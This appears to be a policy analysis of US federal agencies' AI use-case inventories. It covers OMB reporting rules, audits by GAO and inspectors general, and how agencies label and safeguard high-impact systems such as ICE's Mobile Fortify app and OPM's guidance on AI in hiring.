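The definition of AI is broad enough to include old statistical methods. In its 2024 guidance, OMB told agencies that no system is "too simple" to qualify as AI because it has few parameters, uses a basic type of model or learned from little data. Under that wording, an agency that predicts loan defaults with a regression model, which fits a formula to past data, must list the model. Software that applies only human-written rules does not count, even if it makes the same decisions. In 2025 OMB kept the statutory definition of AI and pointed agencies to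 its current memo for technical details.

It is unclear how many entries simple models add. Some are probably trivial, such as forecasts of office supply needs. But a simple model can help decide who receives a benefit or gets audited, so excluding simple models would shorten the list but could also remove high-risk systems. Agencies also find it hard to decide which systems count as AI. The State Department, for example, removed 15 entries after deciding that they were not AI.

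OMB has changed its position on commercial products more than once. The 2020 executive order left out AI inside common products, and OMB's draft guidance for 2024 left out unmodified commercial tools that staff used for routine work. The final version dropped that exclusion, according to FedScoop's *White House releases final guidance for 2024 AI use case inventories* (2024). Agencies instead had to say whether each use relied entirely on commercial or freely available products. This change probably added many mundane tools to the 2024 total, but agencies were also adopting chatbots at the time, and the published totals don't show how much each contributed.

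### Reporting common uses as a group

In 2025 OMB looked for a middle course. It concluded that the law did not let agencies omit common commercial tools entirely, so it allowed them to report twenty types of use as a group:

- **Writing and information:** producing first drafts, improving written text, using AI features in word processors, summarising long reports, making charts and searching agency information
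- **Office administration:** scheduling meetings, logging time, transcribing or summarising meetings and interviews, sorting email, planning routes, booking travel and cataloguing storerooms
- **Communications:** editing images and video, scheduling social media posts and selecting news articles
- **Information technology:** generating code, managing security controls, sorting help-desk tickets and unlocking devices by face

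For each type, an agency states whether it uses AI in that way, names the product and estimates the number of licences or users. *Consolidated AI Use Cases* (2025) from OSHRC, the commission that hears workplace-safety disputes, shows how little this involves. The commission answered "no" for transcription. For image editing, it answered "yes", named Microsoft 365 apps and chose the range 1–100. Larger agencies can use the same method. DOE, the Energy Department, publishes its group list separately, with estimated licence counts.

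An agency must still enter a high-impact use individually, even if it falls into one of the twenty types. Veterans Affairs, for instance, gave the high-impact label to a Forescout security tool that detects unusual behaviour and enforces rules automatically. Another agency could report a security tool as part of the group if it decided the label did not apply. Grouping therefore saves work on mundane tools, but how safely it does so depends on how well agencies apply the label. Grouping also covers code generation and network security, where an agency may be using a much more capable model than it needs for scheduling meetings.

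Group reporting has not removed all office software from the main list. It is optional, and agencies must still lean towards listing uses outside the twenty types. GovExec found 102 entries involving a version of Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Some may be high-impact or have unusual purposes, but many probably resemble the uses that OMB wanted agencies to group.

### What two tools must report

An agency might use one AI tool to transcribe its staff meetings and another to identify suspects by facial recognition. The transcription tool fits one of the twenty common types, so the agency can report it with three answers. The facial recognition tool needs its own entry. It is in an area that OMB presumes to be high-impact, but the agency answers the nine risk questions only after full deployment.

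| | Meeting transcription | Facial recognition, in pilot | Facial recognition, deployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it appears | Group list | Individual entry | Individual entry |
| Maximum number of fields | 3 | 23 | 32 |
| Purpose, outputs and data | No | Yes | Yes |
| Testing, independent review and appeals | No | No | Yes |

During the pilot, the agency answers only the general questions. For example, it might describe the tool's output as a ranked set of possible matches. It also reports whether the system has security authorisation and whether it uses demographic traits such as race or sex as inputs.

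For a deployed tool, seven of the nine extra questions cover the seven minimum practices. The other two cover how the tool could affect people and whether it has had an independent review.

Agencies left many of these answers blank in 2025, although a blank is not always an omission, because pilots do not have to answer.

The agency can avoid all nine questions if it decides that the match is not a principal basis for any decision. The tool would then join the 110 entries that agencies marked as presumed high-impact but not high-impact. A search of the data for "high-impact" also counts those entries, giving 555 instead of 445.

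OMB's common type for transcription covers interviews as well as meetings, and the same product that records staff meetings could also transcribe asylum interviews, where an error could affect the outcome of a case. If officials relied on the transcript as a principal basis for their decision, the agency would have to label the use high-impact and enter it individually.

OMB also shortened the form in 2025. The 2024 version included questions about how long staff had waited for developer tools and whether they had received timely messages about computing resources, neither of which would help a reviewer find a dangerous system. But FedScoop's *Trump White House issues internal federal guidance on AI reporting* notes that OMB removed some useful questions about risk too. For high-impact uses, agencies no longer have to report whether the AI can act without human intervention, whether people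 can opt out, or whether it performs much worse for some demographic groups. Knowing which systems act on their own would give reviewers an easy way to decide which to examine first.

OMB's guidance does not estimate the staff hours per entry, so how much time a shorter form or group reporting would save is unknown. OMB does not appear to have published instructions for the 2026 inventory, but it may have sent them to agencies privately, as it did in June 2025.

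### What the inventory leaves out

Some of the government's most consequential uses of AI never reach the public inventory. The 2025 rules exclude or allow agencies to withhold several kinds:

- **Defence:** The Defense Department doesn't submit an inventory. In 2024 OMB still wanted aggregate figures from it, but the 2025 guidance contains no such request.
- **Intelligence and national security systems:** Intelligence agencies are exempt, and civilian agencies leave out AI that forms part of a national security system.
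- **Basic and applied research:** This stays out unless the AI already controls or significantly influences decisions about individuals, has an approved path into operations, or belongs to a project to build a particular application for the agency.
- **Withheld uses:** Agencies may keep a use out of the public list if publishing it would conflict with the law or government-wide policy. They may not do so to avoid embarrassment or because the public never interacts with the system.

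The published 2025 file includes 24 entries whose details agencies withheld, 15 of them at NASA. The full number of withheld uses may be higher, because agencies can also remove whole entries before publication. OMB can still see uses that agencies withhold only from the public.

Brookings adds that the inventory does not account for AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting initiative President Trump launched in 2025. Removing routine civilian tools from the inventory would not free reviewers to examine military or intelligence AI, because a civilian agency's AI officer has no authority over those systems.

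## Do auditors find too many entries or missing ones?

Auditors have found both. They report more surplus entries than missing ones, but most of the surplus entries are research projects. The missing entries include tools for checking taxpayers' identities, building criminal cases and detecting loan fraud. No auditor set out to test whether either problem has weakened reviews, so that is harder to tell.

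### Surplus entries on the early lists

In its December 2023 review, GAO compared the fiscal 2022 lists of 20 agencies, about 1,200 uses, with the official instructions. Five agencies gave complete information for every use, and the other 15 had gaps or errors. Thirteen left out required details, such as a use's stage of development or the office responsible for it. Nine described the stage in words that the form did not allow, such as "FDA approved" at Veterans Affairs. Four had duplicate entries.

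Research uses that agencies should not have listed under the rules made up 22% of entries, and some other entries were not AI. This is the best evidence from any audit that agencies list too much. But GAO counted entries that broke the rules, not mundane tools, and it did not report that the extra entries delayed any reviews.

GAO's method also made surplus entries easier to find than missing ones, because its staff mainly tested the lists that agencies had submitted. The SBA was one of three agencies that reported no AI, but GAO's *AI in Small Business Contracting*, published in May 2026, reports that the SBA had adopted a machine-learning tool in 2021 to prevent fraud in pandemic loan programmes.

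The 2023 review allows a rough test of dilution. GAO told several agencies that they still lacked the plans that the 2020 executive order required for fixing or retiring their AI. If long lists were the obstacle, the agencies without plans should be the ones with the most entries. Some did have long lists, with 285 uses at Commerce and 87 at Health and Human Services. But the personnel agency had listed only three and the Education Department one, while GAO did not cite the Energy Department, which had listed 117. The test is crude, since a plan can exist on paper without leading to any review, but a long list cannot be the reason an agency with one entry had no plan.

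GAO's February 2024 audit of Homeland Security covered only cybersecurity. The department's 2022 inventory listed 21 uses, according to Federal News Network, and two of them concerned cybersecurity. Officials told GAO that one of the two was not AI. Nextgov's *DHS inventory of AI systems for cybersecurity is ‘not accurate’* (2024) identifies it as Automated Scoring and Feedback, a tool that models cyber threats. The department reviewed entries before adding them but did not check whether they were AI.

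GAO then assessed the other tool, which detects personal information so that staff do not share it unnecessarily. The department had fully adopted four of 11 recommended practices for managing the tool and partly adopted five. Although its list of systems was short, it had not documented the sources of the data used to develop the tool or assessed their reliability. A year later, the department's inspector general credited it with taking stock of its AI but named 20 areas for improvement, according to Nextgov's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds* (2025).

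### The IRS stops checking its entries

GAO's March 2026 audit of the IRS is the closest look so far at the staff who check entries. Over nearly two years, GAO interviewed officials and tested the IRS's internal inventory for blank fields, duplicates and inconsistent dates. It also looked for tools the IRS had left out.

The internal inventory held 126 active uses in June 2025, up from 10 in August 2022, and 77 of them were still in development. The IRS had marked 65 of the 126 as sensitive or as research exempt from publication. Only 25 of the other 61 appeared among the individual entries that the Treasury published in January 2026.

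GAO found at least one quality problem in 62 entries. More than a quarter of the uses had no stated benefit. Nearly 10% lacked a status or a stage of development, and at least 10% did not list every business unit involved. These gaps would make it harder for a reviewer to find out whether a system was running and whom to ask about it.

Another problem was that some entries combined several uses. The IRS built an AI tool to help select tax returns for research audits, and two other units later began using it to choose returns for enforcement audits. Officials said the IRS kept all three uses in one entry because they had a similar goal. GAO wanted separate entries, which would make the list longer but let the agency weigh the risks of each use and decide whether it was high-impact.

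The IRS had two kinds of review in 2024, and it suspended both in early 2025 for different reasons. In the first, its AI governance team checked the quality of each entry. Team members often had to meet the people responsible for a system to understand it, which took time. The IRS suspended these checks because the team was losing staff. Between January and May 2025, it lost more than three-quarters of its people, including contractors.

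By May the team was accepting entries that gave only a name, a contact and a business unit. Officials said they preferred partial entries to none, and that these helped them meet OMB's requirements on time. So when the IRS was short of staff, it kept adding entries but stopped checking them.

The second kind of review examined the systems themselves. A panel of experts from several units read the documents for each use, decided whether it affected rights or safety, and advised on whether it was ready to deploy. A board then reviewed the riskiest uses again. The IRS suspended both steps in March 2025 because federal policy was changing. It did not cite staff cuts or the number of entries. The suspension left business units to oversee their own AI.

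In February 2026 the IRS restored central expert review, but only for high-impact uses. A team that includes tax professionals, data scientists and lawyers now checks that the required safeguards are in place. This limit saves the experts time, but they no longer see every use, so they could miss a dangerous system that isn't labeled high-impact.

GAO found one direct link between poor entries and the review of risky systems. In autumn 2024, the IRS was using the deployment dates in its inventory to schedule reviews before an OMB deadline. Some of the dates were wrong, which put the agency at risk of missing the deadline. After GAO pointed this out, the IRS corrected them and could prioritize some reviews. Removing mundane tools from the inventory would not have fixed the dates.

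GAO recommended that the IRS's form require owners to complete key fields when they first submit a use, which would help officials decide which entries to review first. The form could reject blank answers with little work from reviewers, but it couldn't detect false ones. GAO acknowledged that checking the existing entries would need resources. The IRS agreed with all eight of the audit's recommendations.

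### Tools that the IRS left out

The IRS's Criminal Investigation unit had several contracted AI tools that gather online information to help build criminal cases. In June 2025 none was in the inventory, although IRS policy required all unclassified AI to be listed. Officials told GAO that they had found OMB's 2024 rules unclear about commercial tools and worried about revealing sensitive information outside law enforcement. They planned to submit seven more uses. GAO suggested describing sensitive tools in general terms and keeping the details in a separate list.

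The IRS had also omitted the AI that its contractor ID.me uses to verify taxpayers' identities, including biometric technology. IRS officials said they had not known that ID.me was using AI. They began adding two entries after GAO raised the matter in June 2025.

More tools may be missing from the inventory. About 80% of the uses it lists involved contractors, and a procurement official said that the IRS had not examined thousands of contracting documents. One official had tested keyword searches and thought they could work. The IRS also had software, listed in its own inventory, with an AI feature for searching the full text of contracts. But in May 2025 the procurement office had no plans to search its existing contracts.

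The IRS also listed some tools late. Eleven uses took about a year or more to reach the inventory. One was a tool for spotting employees who might misuse IRS systems. Work on it began in November 2022, but the IRS didn't list it until June 2025.

### The Small Business Administration

The SBA did not publish an inventory until March 12, 2026, more than five years after the executive order that required one. GAO compared the agency's actions with the rules and asked officials to explain each year's gap.

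SBA officials said they had believed the agency had no AI to report for 2021 to 2023. They had missed the loan-fraud tool because they had not asked about AI outside the chief information officer's department. In 2024 the SBA introduced a form for collecting AI uses from the whole agency and compiled an internal list of 21. It promised on its website to publish an inventory by December 2024, but none appeared. Officials could not tell GAO why, or whether they had sent the list to OMB. The staff responsible had left, and nobody had documented the key decisions.

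In March 2025 the SBA paused all its AI while new managers reviewed it. Officials said that by then every use on the internal list was paused or shut down, or had never been deployed. The inventory the agency finally published contained seven new uses with operational dates in 2025, but officials described them as early projects that did not yet involve end users. In February 2026 the agency was still deciding who should be responsible for the inventory. GAO recommended written procedures and clear roles, and the SBA agreed.

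The inspector general's September 2026 advisory concerned the fraud-detection pilot missing from this list. FedScoop reported that the SBA had not convened its AI governance board and had no process for identifying high-impact uses. Managers said they had spent the past year improving the agency's basic technology.

Timing may explain why the pilot is missing from the inventory. FedScoop also describes a $300,000 contract for a fraud-prevention pilot that the SBA signed with Palantir, a data-analysis company, in January 2026. If this is the same project, it started after the year the inventory covers, although agencies must list planned uses too. Timing would not explain why managers rejected the high-impact label.

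Dilution is a poor explanation for these problems. The SBA had 21 uses on its internal list and seven on its public one. SBA (2026) publishes common commercial tools in a separate group list. An official could have read all seven public entries in an hour. The agency lacked a person in charge of the inventory and a reliable way to learn what its offices were doing.

### Published plans and missing reviews

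The Agriculture Department kept up with its published documents much better than the SBA, but it also neglected reviews. The USDA inspector general's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026) examined all 82 operational uses in the department's 2024 inventory. The department had appointed a chief AI officer and published a strategy, a compliance plan and an inventory. It had not updated its internal policies, written a policy for generative AI, or put in place the minimum practices for high-impact uses.

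Inspectors picked eight uses whose descriptions suggested they might be high-impact, then asked for the analysis behind each classification. The chief information officer's staff had not carried out or documented the required reviews. Because the inspectors chose likely cases, the result does not show how often reviews were missing across all 82 uses. But the inspectors found these cases by reading the inventory's descriptions, so the list was still short and clear enough to help them.

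The inspectors also found that 73 of the 82 uses had gone into operation without a security authorisation, a senior official's formal decision that a system may run. They could not confirm that the inventory was complete, because the department relied entirely on an annual request for staff to report their own AI uses. The inspectors warned that this could create a false sense of security.

If paperwork were displacing reviews, we would expect an agency to have its public documents in order and its reviews undone. However, USDA OIG said the cause was that the department had put AI adoption ahead of security and governance. Nothing in its findings suggests that the same staff would have reviewed risky systems if they had had fewer entries to collect.

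The Veterans Affairs inspector general reviewed AI in clinical care rather than the inventory. *VA Watchdog Flags Patient Safety Risks from AI Use*, from FEDagent, reports that the inspector general warned of a potential risk to patients in a preliminary memo. The department's health service had no formal way to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI. Veterans Affairs has labelled more uses high-impact than any other agency, so even an agency that applies the label widely can lack a system for following up on risks.

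Journalists have found other gaps by comparing versions of the public list. After Homeland Security's 2026 update, one critic complained to FedScoop that a high-impact tool for immigration interviews had operated for a year before it appeared in the public inventory. The department also deleted its entry for a customer-service assistant at the Transportation Security Administration without explanation.

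### Staff cuts compared with list growth

Only the IRS case has enough figures to compare the effect of a growing list with the effect of losing staff. The agency's internal inventory grew from 107 AI uses in December 2024 to 126 in June 2025, while its governance team lost more than three-quarters of its people. The table's baseline is the team's size and workload in December 2024. The last column excludes all 59 uses that the IRS classed as improving its own efficiency, the group with the most office tools.

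| | December 2024 | June 2025 | June 2025, without efficiency uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses in the inventory | 107 | 126 | 67 |
| Staff, as a share of the earlier team | 100% | under 25% | under 25% |
| Entries per person, relative to December 2024 | 1 | over 4.7 | over 2.5 |

Even if the list had not grown, each remaining person would have had more than four times as many entries as before. Removing the efficiency uses would have only partly offset the loss of staff. It would also have removed some systems that deserve attention, such as tools that screen job applicants' résumés or watch employees for suspicious behaviour. The comparison assumes that every entry takes equal work, which is unlikely, but the loss of staff is so large that it is probably the main cause of the increased workload under any reasonable weighting.

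The cuts affected more than the inventory. The IRS's research and analytics unit lost 63 people who had worked on AI at least part of the time, about 10% of the unit's staff. The procurement office, which would have to find AI in contracts, lost more than 40% of its staff between May and June 2025. A hiring freeze kept the agency from replacing its AI experts, and GAO found that it had no plan to fill the skill gaps. One technology team lost half its members and stopped supporting 10 of its 11 AI projects, so the cuts reduced both AI development and the capacity to oversee it.

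The governance team's account to GAO gives some support to the dilution argument. The team managed the inventory, advised the owners of AI systems and assessed proposals for new ones. Officials said that with so few people left, they struggled to keep pace with proposals and would find it hard to take on more oversight. But most of the pressure came from staff cuts, and the work the IRS says it dropped for lack of staff was checking entries, not expert review of risky systems.

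Listing everything may well have contributed to the incomplete entries. To meet OMB's deadlines and keep recording new uses, the IRS accepted less information. With fewer mundane tools to record, the team might have had time to ask for more detail about the rest.

It is a weaker explanation for the missing systems. The officials who failed to report tools gave other reasons. They did not know that the rules covered contractors, they worried about secrecy, or nobody had asked them. Simpler rules might have prevented some of these omissions, but a simple exemption for commercial products could have let officials legitimately omit the criminal-investigation tools.

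A full list can also save work. Two IRS units had separately built AI to find potential audit issues on the same tax form. Officials in one unit told GAO they might have avoided the time and expense of their newer tool if they had known about the other. GAO also found at least six tools for extracting data from paper tax forms, spread across five units. Such duplicates give reviewers more systems to examine, and staff can find them only if the list includes routine tools.

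### The hours nobody recorded

None of these auditors measured how long reviewers spend on an entry, how staff divided their hours between collecting forms and examining systems, or whether reviews of high-impact uses became shorter as lists grew. GAO reported that the two IRS units most involved in AI spent more than $58 million on it in fiscal 2024. GAO also named AI oversight as one of the agency's indirect costs but gave no amount.

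Dilution is also hard for auditors to detect because they check whether agencies have followed rules that require a nearly complete list. They may report an unlisted transcription tool as an error, but they have nothing to report if an agency lists 50 such tools, even if entering them took a week that an expert needed for other work. So although no audit has found that registers are too long, this is only weak evidence that they aren't.

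To test for dilution directly, an auditor would need timesheets or review logs from before and after an agency's list grew, while its staff numbers stayed about the same. It would also help to compare agencies that report common tools as a group with agencies that enter them individually, if they had similar staff and systems.

The Agriculture Department may soon provide useful evidence. In response to its inspector general, it agreed to require OMB's impact assessment template for every AI use to determine which are high-impact. Its target date is September 30, 2026. It also promised a checklist for all technology purchases, with the chief AI officer or a delegate approving or rejecting each submission. These steps should catch risky systems that the department has never assessed, but they also require a detailed form for its most mundane tools. If each assessment took four hours, an invented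 figure, the 82 operational uses would take 328 hours, or about eight weeks of one person's time.

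## Do high-impact systems get the label and the checks?

Agencies put many high-impact systems into service before they had finished checking them, and some agencies avoided the checks by changing a system's label or status. Neither problem was clearly worse at agencies with long lists of registered systems.

### Safeguards at the April deadline

OMB gave agencies until April 3, 2026 to carry out the seven minimum practices for each high-impact use or stop using the AI. On April 15, Brookings reported that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about safeguards. The finding mostly describes conditions before the deadline, because agencies had to send OMB their inventories by December 22, 2025. OMB last updated its consolidated file on April 14, according to GovExec, but the update apparently left out at least one large correction. AI Analytics counts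 only 45 high-impact uses in the file with completed testing, while Veterans Affairs alone published safeguard answers for 90 deployed uses in April.

Brookings also counted a safeguard as missing if the agency described it as "in process" on a system already in use. That rule is sensible for testing and impact assessments, which should come before deployment, but it treats a half-finished review the same as a blank answer. GAO reached a more favourable result in February, finding that Homeland Security's inventory contained the required information, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). Some of the department's safeguard answers at the time were "in progress", which completes the form even though the safeguard may not exist yet.

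Appeals were the furthest behind. Agencies answered the question about appeals for 128 high-impact uses. AI Analytics found that 16 of these had an established process and 78 had one under development, while agencies said appeals did not apply to the other 34. Agencies gave no answer for the remaining 317 uses, but many of these were pilots or planned systems that did not require one.

FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* and found that their responses to the deadline varied widely. Veterans Affairs filled in all nine fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, including tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. It also retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment. The Labor Department said it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper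 guardrails, but in its inventory it described monitoring as still under development and independent review as incomplete.

The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, and Homeland Security had not posted updates when FedScoop checked. Homeland Security had been in a partial shutdown for more than 50 days, though it had known about the deadline for a year.

### Extensions, waivers and changes of status

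Agencies had struggled with an earlier deadline too. President Biden's rules required similar safeguards by December 1, 2024, but OMB granted one-year extensions for 206 uses, according to *Federal Agencies Double AI Use Cases in 2024* (Werner, 2024). Agencies said it was difficult to arrange independent evaluations and complete impact assessments. OMB's first list that month included 227 uses with a risk label, so if all 206 came from it, agencies needed more time for about nine in ten. The shortfall was therefore already severe when the list was about half the length of the 2025 inventory, although the 2024 list had itself more than doubled in a year.

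Agencies have made little use of waivers since then. FedScoop found that the Energy Department was one of the few agencies with a waiver in use. The waiver excused a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review, which was not required because the department had labelled the tool not high-impact.

An agency can more easily relabel a system as not high-impact than waive a practice. A waiver covers only the practices it names, and the agency must recertify the waiver every year. If the agency instead decides that the use is not high-impact, none of the seven practices is required.

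Homeland Security did some of this when it updated its inventory in July, as told in FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). The department completed most of the missing safeguard fields but deleted others:

- Customs and Border Protection (CBP) removed the high-impact label from a tool called Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity. It gave no reason and erased the safeguard answers it had already filled in.
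- Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved a licence-plate reader that had been operating since September 2025 back to pilot status. It erased the safeguard answers, all of which had been "in progress".

The form no longer required these answers once the label or stage changed. But only small, short pilots are exempt from the minimum practices, and ICE did not explain how a tool already in operation qualified.

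Other changes were closer to what OMB intended. ICE retired Hurricane Score, which since 2019 had rated how likely people were to abscond while their immigration cases were pending. It is unclear whether the safeguard rules prompted this. The Transportation Security Administration labelled a screening tool called Answer Engine high-impact and described its safeguards, but marked an appeal process as not applicable. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a non-profit policy group, found that hard to accept for a tool that might stop someone from travelling.

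The department had explained its decisions more fully in December 2024, when it published details of its deadline extensions and described how it determined whether uses presumed to affect rights or safety actually did (DHS, 2024).

### Mobile Fortify

Mobile Fortify is a phone app that ICE agents use to identify people in the field. An agent captures images of a face, fingerprints or an identity document, and the app sends them to CBP, whose systems return possible matches with biographical details. ICE began using the app on May 20, 2025, about seven weeks after OMB issued its memo.

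ICE labelled the app high-impact in January 2026, when agents had been using it for eight months. The app's entry in DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory* lists testing, the impact assessment, independent review, monitoring, operator training, the fail-safe, appeals and user feedback as still in progress. Asked about potential impacts, ICE wrote that it would identify them during the impact assessment.

OMB requires an impact assessment before deployment, but it gave agencies a year, until April 3, to document the minimum practices, so in January ICE could argue that it still had time. Nobody outside the department could tell whether ICE met that deadline, because the public inventory did not change until the summer. In the update, which EconoTimes dates to June 12, the department said it had established sufficient monitoring for the app, but it published no monitoring results or accuracy rate.

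Responsibility for the app is also split between ICE and CBP. ICE says it did not train, test or evaluate the models, because they belong to CBP, which has its own entry for Mobile Fortify. Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC* objects that no single description shows how the app, CBP's databases and later enforcement decisions fit together. Meanwhile, Anderson (2026) reports in *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* that the department was planning to give the facial recognition technology to local police.

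The inventory's length did not hide Mobile Fortify. The news site 404 Media had reported on it before it appeared in the inventory, Democratic lawmakers wanted to limit its misuse, and ICE had labeled it correctly. A shortage of reviewers could still have delayed the assessment, but the department did not answer FedScoop's questions. The case shows that an agency can correctly identify a high-risk system, disclose that its checks are unfinished, and keep using it.

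### The "principal basis" test

Agencies do not have to run these checks on an unlabelled system. In 2025 they decided that 110 uses in areas presumed to be high-impact did not qualify for the label, usually because the AI's output was not a principal basis for a decision.

Homeland Security relied heavily on this reasoning. In January the department labelled 51 active uses high-impact and decided that another 46 were not, although they were presumed to be, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). Law enforcement accounts for 86 of the department's 238 entries, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026).

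One of the 46 is ELITE, a Palantir tool that extracts addresses from records such as rap sheets and warrants to help ICE officers find people. The department argues that the tool produces only addresses, which officers check before deciding what to do. Officers do make the decision, but a wrong address that they fail to catch could still send a team to the wrong home, and the exemption means ICE does not have to measure how often the tool's addresses are wrong.

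FedScoop notes that the Biden-era definitions, like the current memo's, depended on the phrase "principal basis." The bigger change was to the list of uses presumed to be risky. Under Biden, OMB presumed that a listed use was risky if AI would "control or significantly influence" the outcome. OMB now presumes it only for AI "that serves as a principal basis" for action in a listed area. Read literally, the presumption covers only systems that already meet the most disputed part of the definition, so an agency can reject both by saying that its AI is not a principal basis for action.

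Offices within the same department have read the phrase differently. Brookings found that ICE withheld the label whenever an output was not the principal basis for a decision, while CBP applied it to some uses whose output was "not used as the sole basis". CBP's reading fits the memo better, since a decision can have several principal bases. At the Justice Department, two offices listed what appears to be the same tool, PATTERN, which predicts whether prisoners will reoffend. Only one marked it high-impact, although officials have used its scores to determine who is eligible for early release.

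Brookings matched more than 1,000 entries by agency and name to see how labels changed between 2024 and 2025. Among the matched uses, 175 kept a risk label, 32 lost one and eight gained one. The 32 included nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, among them a tool that sorts threats reported to FBI field offices. For more than half of the 32, the agency said the output was not the principal basis for a decision. The true number of lost labels may be higher, because the method could not track renamed systems.

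A downgrade can be correct, and 32 out of 207 is a minority. But Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings considers the test "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, who worked on Biden's policy, told FedScoop that it is hard to say whether an output is a principal basis when a person combines it with other information. She thinks it would be much easier to ask whether the AI plays any part in the decision. Asking that would probably miss fewer high-impact systems, but it would also bring in many tools that summarise a file or look up a rule. Reviewers would then need either more time or a shorter set of checks for the least influential tools.

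### Two labels in 447 entries

Health and Human Services lists more AI uses than any other agency but labelled only two high-impact. Both check people's identities. The department lists both as not yet deployed, but it also wrote that a contractor had been using one since 2024. It decided that 13 other uses that were presumed high-impact were not. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’* compared the two years and found that none of the four uses with a risk label in 2024 kept it.

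One of the four is a Palantir system that extracts information about the parents of children separated from their families at the border. The department says the system is narrowly focused on finding key facts in scanned notices. But if it misses a fact, staff may take longer to trace a parent.

Another tool processes reports about the safety of children released from the department's care. In 2024 the department said the tool would recommend which reports staff should read first. A very similar entry for 2025 mentions only extracting facts and checking that forms are complete. If the department dropped the ranking function, the lower label may be right. If it only rewrote the description, the tool's recommendations could still delay an urgent report, and no one would be required to test them.

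A planned tool for nursing scholarships is harder to defend as low-risk. It would read applicants' essays and do "the first cut at scoring", but the department did not even list it as presumed high-impact. OMB's definition of high-impact includes access to education, and an applicant with a low first score may never get a careful second reading.

The department's mission explains part of the gap with Veterans Affairs. Brookings counts 89 health and medical uses at Health and Human Services and 166 at Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals and treats patients directly. Research and regulatory tools should get the label less often. That could justify a much lower share of high-impact uses, but two labels in 447 entries is so few that an outside reviewer should look at the rest. FedScoop said it could not tell from the published information whether the department had misclassified anything,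 and the department did not respond to its questions.

### The hiring memo

In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, applied the principal-basis test to recruitment. In a memo to agency heads, Kupor (2026), in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, advised that four kinds of use are generally not high-impact:

- drafting job announcements, qualification requirements and interview questions
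- helping officials evaluate individual applicants
- checking a file for missing documents before a job offer
- analysing completed hiring in aggregate

The advice on evaluating applicants is the most contentious, because OMB presumes that AI used for hiring decisions is high-impact.

Kupor, OPM's director, argues that the basis of a decision is whatever justifies it. Suppose a model picks out the lines of a résumé that bear on a job's minimum qualifications. An official then reads the application, compares it with the requirements and records reasons drawn from it. On Kupor's account, the decision is based on the application, not the model's summary.

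He does not accept a human signature as enough. The agency should treat the use as high-impact if officials approve the model's results without reviewing the underlying record, if they give reasons that merely restate the model's, or if nobody can trace the scores back to the job's criteria and the applicant's answers. But even a tool that ranks candidates can go without the label if officials can trace and certify its scores. The memo includes sample wording that agencies can adapt to document such a decision.

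OPM wanted agencies to be less cautious about using AI in hiring. In *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, Starr, OPM's chief information officer, writes that many assumed any such use was high-impact. Starr blames the incentives, because an employee who tries AI risks being accused of misuse, while other people get the benefits of faster hiring. Federal hiring takes 87 days on average, against a target of 80.

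Quinn Anex-Ries, an analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, welcomes the clearer instructions but disagrees with the conclusion about applicants. In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), he argues that a tool can greatly affect an outcome without being its principal basis. A summary or recommendation is likely to influence who gets the job, even if an official makes the final choice. He and OPM both say that the label only requires safeguards and does not ban a tool.

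Kupor's conditions answer part of this objection, because an official who simply accepts a recommendation would bring the tool back under the label. But it is hard to find out whether officials do this. OPM asks agencies that screen applicants with AI to sample its outputs for accuracy, but the minimum practices apply only to labelled uses. The conditions are also in tension with the aim of saving time, because an official who reads every application in full gains little from a summary. The large savings come from reading less, which makes the decision depend more on the model.

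ICE had labelled a similar tool high-impact. In January it began using OpenAI's GPT-4 to score job applicants' résumés, although it had not finished the testing or the impact assessment, and by July it had retired the tool. Under OPM's advice, another agency could use much the same software without the label if its officials reviewed and certified the scores.

### Copilot and other false alarms

Agencies sometimes make the opposite error. The Energy Department first labelled two Microsoft products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365, as high-impact, then removed the label from both in April. They had been its only deployed high-impact uses, so the department no longer had any safeguards to report.

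The timing was convenient, and the department did not respond when FedScoop asked for comment. But the new label is probably correct if staff use Copilot to draft emails and summarise documents, since few significant decisions would rest on the output. The original label would have required the department to apply all the minimum practices to ordinary office software. Wrongly labelling Copilot high-impact takes far more of reviewers' time than listing it without that label.

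Other cases are harder to judge because uses that can sound mundane might still cause harm. The Labor Department's only high-impact use removes personal information from records, and mistakes might expose private data. Veterans Affairs gave the label to a call-centre voice bot, which might keep a veteran from reaching someone who could help.

### Did agencies with longer lists do worse?

If long lists weakened scrutiny, agencies with the most entries should tend to have the weakest safeguards. The table shows the length of each agency's list alongside what FedScoop found after the April deadline.

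| Agency | Entries, 2025 | High-impact, 2025 | Safeguards after the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health and Human Services | 447 | 2 | No update; neither use listed as deployed |
| NASA | 425 | 1 | Monitoring and independent review unfinished |
| Veterans Affairs | 367 | 215 | All fields filled in for 90 deployed uses |
| Energy | 340 | 29 | Label removed from both deployed uses |
| Justice | 314 | 114 | No update when FedScoop checked |
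| Homeland Security | 238 | 55 | Most fields filled in by July |
| State | 60 | 3 | No appeal information for two uses |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 29 | 2 | Incomplete for its one deployed use |

There is no clear pattern between the length of an agency's list and how completely or promptly it documents its high-impact uses. Veterans Affairs has the third-longest list and by far the most high-impact uses, yet it published the most complete answers. The Environmental Protection Agency had only one deployed high-impact use to document and had not finished. Homeland Security has a shorter list than Veterans Affairs but was months behind it.

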